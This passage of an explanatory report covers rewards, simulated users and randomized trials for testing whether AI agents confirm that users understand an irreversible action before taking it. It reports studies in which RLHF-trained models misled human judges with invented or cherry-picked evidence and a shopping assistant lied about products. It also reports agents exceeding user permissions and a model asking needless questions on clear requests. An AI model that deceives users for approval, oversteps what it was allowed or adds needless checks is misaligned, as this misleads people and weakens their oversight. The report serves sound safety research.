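Teaching to the test has some value if the test covers every material fact, because the agent will at least cover those facts. But users may learn only to repeat the answers, so some of the withheld questions should describe a new situation, such as a landlord asking for a signed copy of the lease.

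### Reassurance that wins approval

The simplest reward would be the user's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, uses a similar reward. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model earns rewards for answers that the reward model scores highly. A model trained this way can earn more reward by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate.

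Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results within a time limit. The training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and by 18.3 percentage points in the programming task. The story models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence.

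Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. In the code for the story task, they found that the reward model was not given the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The model being trained received a story cut so short that the answer was missing in about 86–88% of cases. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of reward rising while performance on the task got worse.

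This casts a lot of doubt on how large the effect is in ordinary training, but it doesn't settle the matter. Chandna and colleagues reran only one version of the story task and didn't repeat the part with human judges. With the newer model, accuracy no longer fell even when they restored the cuts, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team defends withholding the story as a way to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

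The disputed setup is quite close to an approval request, whatever it means for ordinary training. The owner can't see everything on the drive, so she judges the agent's account mostly by how it sounds. If her approval were the reward, the agent would be in much the same position as a model graded by someone who hasn't read the story. The corrected experiment suggests that the reward should come from a program with access to the facts instead.

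*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason not to reward approval. It found no evidence that assistants persuaded people more when arguing for true claims than for false ones. The study could have missed a real difference, but there is little reason to expect honest explanations to win the most approvals.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

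People may also give better feedback once they know how a decision turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. In ordinary training, a language model standing in for the customer rated the assistant right after the decision. In the new method, the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K.

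The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to lie. In one example, it told the customer that two televisions met the requirement when neither did. The researchers then had 200 people use the two assistants:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
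| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. This is probably the best evidence against rewarding an agent for how users feel when they click "allow".

For the shared drive, a simulation could jump ahead a month to when a colleague needs the office lease. The simulated outcome has to come from the actual state of the drive, or the agent could still gain by describing the drive falsely. The method also works only for outcomes someone thought to simulate, so deleting all 310 contracts will look harmless if no simulated colleague ever needs one.

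Outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose the owner knows she might need one of the contracts, decides the risk is worth taking, and later does need it. She may regret the decision, but the agent did its job. W in the reward above therefore depends on what the user would have chosen with the facts available at the time, not on how things turned out.

### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

Rewarding an agent for each message separately gives it little incentive to ask questions, because a question doesn't complete the task. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply and scoring the resulting conversation. The reward was task success plus an interactivity score from a model acting as judge, minus a penalty for length.

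A model trained this way on coding tasks asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about a text, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on about 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. At these rates, if 900 of every 1,000 requests were clear, it would ask about 249 needless questions and 53 useful ones.

People didn't seem to mind being asked questions. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those who used CollabLLM were more satisfied and finished about 10% sooner than those who used the original model. But they were working on something they cared about, and the questions helped them develop it. Someone interrupted by an agent has less patience, and needless questions make later checks less effective. A reward for approval checks should therefore leave out interactivity. The model could still learn to ask, since a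 useful question raises Q or lowers W later in the conversation.

CollabLLM also trains a different skill from checking comprehension, since it asks only what the user wants.

### Simulated users who understand too readily

All of these methods rely on simulated users, so a reward for comprehension is useful only to the extent that those users misunderstand what real people would. A language model playing the owner will read every word of the request, remember it, and probably not assume that a shared drive works like her laptop. An agent could therefore earn nearly the full reward with an explanation that would confuse many people.

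*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far of simulated users with real people. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, all with the same customer service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information up front and rarely complained when the agent made mistakes. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, while the GPT-4o simulator did so 1% of the time.

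More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. In a small test, telling a simulator about these differences made some behaviors more realistic, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The study didn't measure whether simulators misunderstand things as people do, which matters most for a comprehension check. Because simulators are so cooperative in other ways, they probably also understand too readily.

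*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an agent trained with them might explain things worst to these speakers.

Simulators also estimate trust poorly. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), a language model's trust scores hardly changed when an agent went further than its user allowed. In a study with 30 people, trust dropped sharply after a single overstep, even when the agent had done the work correctly. Rewarding an agent with the model's scores would therefore do little to train it to stop and ask.

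A long training run can make these problems worse, because the agent adapts to the quirks of its simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared agents trained with more and less varied simulated users. The agent trained with the less varied user earned higher rewards, but its success with a different simulator rose at first and then fell as training continued. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that models trained on simulated feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive.

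Training an agent with less helpful simulated users is not enough by itself. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with users who left out information did no better with such users on one benchmark than agents trained with forthcoming ones. The paper's method instead trains agents to track what a task needs and what is still missing. For an approval check, that would mean tracking which material facts the user has shown they understand.

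It would probably help to give each simulated user specific false beliefs. One might believe that deleted files go to a recycle bin, and change its mind only if the agent's explanation contradicts this. Another might be given only the first sentence of the explanation, to simulate someone who stops reading there. The false beliefs should come from real people's mistakes and be about as common in training as they were among those people. There is some precedent for using human data this way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* cites an experiment with the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which an agent trained with a model of human players then worked well with real people.

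The developer must also make sure the simulated user follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulators that leak information, make up facts or end the conversation early, any of which can change the task without changing the reward. In comprehension training, a simulated user that can see the list of material facts would pass the test whatever the agent said.

### Whether anyone has trained such an agent

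No published system appears to have been trained specifically to check that a person understands an action before the agent takes it. NoteAid-Chatbot comes closest, because its reward is a comprehension score, but it doesn't control an action. RLHS rewards good decisions without testing what the user understood, and CollabLLM learns to clarify requests. A developer could combine the three, but it's unclear whether the result would help real users. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with learned user simulators, cautions that its methods haven't been tested with people and that higher rewards don't guarantee that users benefit.

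For now, it seems best to train only the explanations and corrections. Written rules can specify which actions need a check, since the models in DelegationBench asked less often when they had a task to complete. The fixed questions, the marker and the harness's control over the action should also stay outside the training. Otherwise the agent could raise its reward by making the check easier to pass.

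## Evaluating whether a check works

A comprehension check works if people refuse or change the actions they would have regretted, still approve the others, and keep doing both after weeks of use. A developer needs evidence of all three. Results from the first week aren't enough, because by the fifth week people may be answering the question by reflex.

### Why a pass rate or a fall in approvals isn't enough

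The pass rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A high pass rate may just mean that the questions are too easy, and a rising rate may just mean that users have learned which kind of answer is usually right.

A fall in approvals is ambiguous too, because people may only have become warier of everything. Psychologists who study how people spot rare targets, such as tumors in scans, separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe its two measures. Sensitivity is how well a person tells targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before reporting one. For approval requests, sensitivity would be:

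d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The rates below are invented:

| | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40% | 90% | 1.53 |
| Check A | 25% | 80% | 1.52 |
| Check B | 25% | 90% | 1.96 |

Both checks reduce approvals of unsafe actions by the same amount. But with check A, people are no better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and they refuse more of both. A more prominent warning might produce the same caution with less effort than a comprehension check.

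### A randomized trial

A trial of checks for the shared drive and similar cases could go as follows:

1. Write pairs of requests that differ in one fact, which makes one action wanted and the other unwanted.
2. Randomly assign each participant to a plain request, a consequence statement, the statement plus a multiple-choice question, or the statement plus teach-back.
3. Have participants decide on a series of requests and rate how sure they are of each decision.
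4. After the last decision, test their understanding with questions that the check didn't use.
5. Record how long everything took and how demanding participants found it.
6. Let participants use the same design in their own work for several weeks, then repeat steps 3 to 5 with new requests.

In one version of the contracts request, the 310 files are the only copies, and in the other, the accounts drive has copies of them all. Everything else stays the same, so participants can't do well just by refusing any request that mentions contracts. Each participant sees only one version of each pair.

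Unwanted actions are harder to identify. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned task required and seven of which went beyond it. Of the 34 people who decided on every action individually, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, although this wasn't part of the task. Some may have misjudged the request, while others may have been happy for the file to be deleted.

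Yan therefore also compared decisions with the preferences participants had stated beforehand. This is closer to the purpose of a comprehension check, but people can't state a preference about a fact they haven't thought of. In a trial, researchers could tell participants what the firm needs (for example, that it still rents the office). At the end, they could show participants all the facts about each request and ask which requests they would still approve.

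The last three groups should all see the same consequence statement, or the results won't show whether the question added anything. Teach-back also makes people spend longer on the facts, so ideally a fifth group would reread the statement for as long as teach-back takes.

The comprehension test has to come after the last decision, because questions between decisions would give the plain-request group a check as well. Its questions must also be hard to guess. Before their study of coding agents, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 questions about code they had never seen. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the wording probably didn't give away the answers. The researchers also had participants extend their own code, to see whether they could use what they knew. Similarly, a participant in the shared-drive trial could write a reply to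 a colleague who needs the office lease next month.

The Brier score summarizes the confidence ratings. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the participant's stated probability that they decided correctly, and o is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at judging whether their decisions are correct. Hossain and colleagues report that the score improved from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the Cumulative Consent Ledger. But the share of correct decisions also rose, from 68.3% to 80.8%. If participants had always given those percentages as their confidence, they would have scored 0.217 and 0.155, so greater accuracy could explain most of the improvement. A trial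 should therefore also report average confidence on wrong decisions.

Hossain and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six ratings. Measurements of time should include retakes and setup. Yan's participants faced 10.9 prompts instead of 18 when they could write their own permission rules. Including the time spent writing the rules, they saved an estimated 13 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

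When the trial repeats the test after several weeks, the analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including people who have switched the check off. If the most annoyed users drop out of the teach-back group, teach-back will look better than it is.

### How many participants a trial needs

Suppose people who see a good consequence statement still approve 32.5% of unwanted actions, and the researchers hope that a question will reduce this to 24.2%. These were the unsafe approval rates for the chronological log and the ledger. If every decision is independent, the number of unsafe decisions needed in each group is:

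n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An unsafe decision here means any decision about an unwanted action, whatever the participant chooses. The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called its power. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, n is about 460.

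Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because someone who skims one request probably skims the next. The intra-person correlation, ρ, measures how similar one person's decisions are. With m unsafe decisions per person, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as it would if decisions were independent. If m is 6 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so each group needs about 690 unsafe decisions, or 115 people. Doubling the number of decisions per person would reduce this only to about 81 people, and each session would be twice as long.

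Four groups of 115 make 460 people. If the researchers compare three pairs of groups and tighten the 5% limit to allow for the three comparisons, they need about 153 people per group. On the same assumptions, Hossain and colleagues, with 20 people per screen, had only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference between the log and the ledger.

A trial's result depends heavily on what the check is compared with. A trial would need only about nine people per group to detect a fall from 55%, the rate with the conventional prompt, to 24.2%. A company could therefore show with a small trial that its check beats a bare prompt, without showing that the question adds anything to the consequence statement.

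Showing that people still approve wanted actions can take even more participants. Suppose the true approval rate for these actions is 87% with and without the question. A study then needs about 178 people per group, again with six decisions each, to have 80% power to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points.

### When unwanted requests are rare

In ordinary use, perhaps 1 request in 100 is unwanted. At that rate, collecting 690 unsafe decisions per group would take 69,000 requests per group, and the log wouldn't show which requests were unwanted. Counting total approvals wouldn't help either, because the total would barely change. If users still approve 90% of wanted actions, a check that reduces unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2% lowers the total by less than one approval per 1,000 requests.

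Experiments avoid this problem by making half the requests unsafe, but this probably makes people look more careful than they are. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to Caruso and colleagues, rarity mostly makes people want more evidence before they report a target. Rarity may well have a similar effect on people reading requests, although that is a different task from searching images.

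One solution is to plant harmless test requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If a participant handles 30 requests a day and 1 in 100 is a test, this gives six unsafe decisions in 20 working days, the number used in the sample-size example.

Airports have tested their screeners in a similar way for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveler's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

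Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Mixing 50 extra displays that each contained a T into 250 ordinary displays led students to find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets helped because they made targets seem more common, and that the benefit was mostly limited to targets resembling the planted ones.

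Planting fake requests therefore changes the behavior it is meant to measure. The extra displays raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. A researcher who wants to know how careful people normally are should plant very few requests. A company that wants to keep its users alert might plant more, but fake deletions probably won't make anyone more careful about payments.

The evidence for planting test cases as a safeguard is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies tested in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image. When the potential loss is largest, a second approver may be a better use of people's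 time.

### The ethics of planted requests

Planting a test request deceives the user, at least briefly. It seems most defensible when users have agreed to receive a few test requests each month and can opt out without losing access to the agent. The harness must never carry out a test action, whatever the user answers. It should also reveal the test immediately, because a business owner who thinks she has destroyed 310 contracts may start calling her landlord and suppliers. Announcing the tests will probably make people somewhat more careful, but in a randomized trial it should affect every group about equally.

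Airport screeners are trained staff whose job is to find threats, but an office worker who uses an agent to tidy folders might reasonably resent a manager seeing how often they failed. So companies should probably report only group results unless people have agreed to individual monitoring.

Tests that make the agent appear to propose something reckless could also lead users to think it less competent than it is, so the notice afterwards should explain that the harness generated the request. More dangerously, a user who has seen several tests may assume that the next alarming request is also a test and approve it without much thought. It's unclear how often this would happen with agents, which is another reason to plant few requests and to stop when the trial ends.

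### Measures from ordinary use

Developers can also look for signs of regret in ordinary use, ideally after randomly giving the check to only some users.

As a sign that users misunderstood, the harness can count attempts to undo an irreversible action, such as searching for a deleted file, opening an empty recycle bin, or asking support to restore something, as Nick Davidov did with Apple. Complaints help find bad cases but undercount them, partly because some people never notice the loss.

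A regret survey may reach users who haven't noticed that anything went wrong. In the interviews and observations that preceded the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, users accepted plausible work from an agent without checking it thoroughly and realized this only in retrospect. The survey should therefore state the facts before asking about the decision: "310 of the files you deleted in March were the only copies of signed contracts. Knowing this, would you still have approved?" It should also cover refusals, because users can regret those too. Some effects take months to appear, so it makes sense to ask more than once.

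Users' general satisfaction is much less informative. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task when they decided on each action individually, and only about 40% when they wrote their own rules. But their ratings of control, effort, understanding and predictability didn't differ reliably between the two designs.

Approval time can rule out careful reading but can't establish it. At 240 words a minute, the 60-word consequence statement for the contracts takes about 15 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it. Someone who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. In the code reviews studied by Yu and colleagues, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, but they wrote fewer comments. The pull requests probably spent the extra hours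 waiting in a queue.

### Testing the agent without people

Before recruiting participants, a developer can test the agent's side of the check. The agent has to choose the right facts, ask a question that separates people who understand from people who don't, spot a wrong answer, and wait to act until the user has corrected it. Several benchmarks and experiments from 2026 test parts of this process.

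Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, studied whether customer-service agents give users the facts they need for a decision. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the system could cancel only the entire order. One agent explained this limit, and the user decided to keep the order. Another agent didn't mention it, and the user confirmed the cancellation.

The researchers then supplied the facts missing from failed conversations, using successful conversations about the same task. This corrected the agent's first change to the records in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message wordier. Missing facts therefore seem to explain some of the failures, at least for the older models in this experiment. The scoring is too coarse for an approval request, though, because it records whether a message mentions any consequence. "This will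 free space" would count even if the agent didn't mention the contracts.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) cites a useful rule from mathematics teaching that nobody should be able to answer a question correctly while holding the misconception it is meant to detect. A student who thinks that subtracting with negative numbers always gives a negative result will get (−8) − (−5) = −3 right but (−5) − (−8) = 3 wrong. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the 343 right answers that students had reached by flawed reasoning.

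The question "Will the lease still be in its folder next month?" has the same weakness. An owner who wrongly thinks the lease will be in the recycle bin would still correctly answer "no". A developer can screen an agent's questions by working out how someone with each common misunderstanding would answer.

Imran and Bulathwela also tested whether models can detect flawed reasoning behind a right answer. The best-balanced model, Gemini 3 Flash, detected 84% of these cases and accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning. Only 1.6% of responses had flawed reasoning behind a right answer, so the model would still raise about four false alarms for every detection. If 30% of users misunderstood a request, a check with the same error rates would raise about one false alarm for every six detections.

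An experiment with mistaken users more closely resembles an approval request. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to delete a folder and adds "It is empty", but the folder's record shows one item. The 27 earlier models that reliably acted when such claims were true also acted on false ones 28% of the time on average. The newest Claude and GPT models in the experiment never acted on false claims.

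The models' caution depended on what their tools showed them. In another task, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight reservation, and two reservations matched the name. When the search results showed that there were two, the newest models never canceled one without asking. When the results showed only the first, with no sign of another, they canceled it in at least 93% of runs. A test should therefore vary what the agent can see as well as what the user believes.

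Scoring whether a check spots a mistake is easier than scoring whether it corrects one. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), language models tutored simulated students who had specific misconceptions about mathematics, then gave each student a new problem. The tutors succeeded in 42.1% of conversations when the scoring required an exact match with the right answer, and in 81.3% of the same conversations when another model judged whether the student had understood. Human annotators largely agreed with the model's judgments.

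The tutors, all small models, also did about equally well whether they received the student's real misconception or a wrong one. An agent checking comprehension could likewise identify the owner's mistake correctly, then give a standard explanation that doesn't address it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a scoring rule worth copying for testing whether an agent holds off when it should. An assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one version of the conversation the user accepts, and in the other the user ignores the proposal. Weeks later a sales pitch arrives, and the agent gets credit only if it declines the pitch in the first version and asks the user in the second. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The best combination of model and memory system got only 23%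 of the pairs right. The users in the second version never responded to the proposal, so the test doesn't show what an agent does after a user gives a wrong answer.

DelegationBench doesn't show this either, because an agent that asks a question always gets the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." Pochampally's survey of related work describes AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents exceed their authority, and AgentAbstain, which tests whether they abstain when they should. Neither seems to test a user's understanding.

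No 2026 benchmark appears to test whether an agent can identify the facts that matter to a particular user, write a good comprehension question about an action, or, after a wrong answer, delay an irreversible action until a new answer shows that the user understands. A developer could build such a benchmark from pairs of simulated users who differ in one belief. For example, two owners might each ask an agent to delete contracts from a drive that has no recycle bin. The first knows the deletion is permanent and wants it anyway, while the second thinks she can get the contracts back. The agent would score only if it went ahead for the first owner and held off for the second until it had corrected her. In some runs, the second owner should reply to the correction with just "got it", to test whether the agent asks again.
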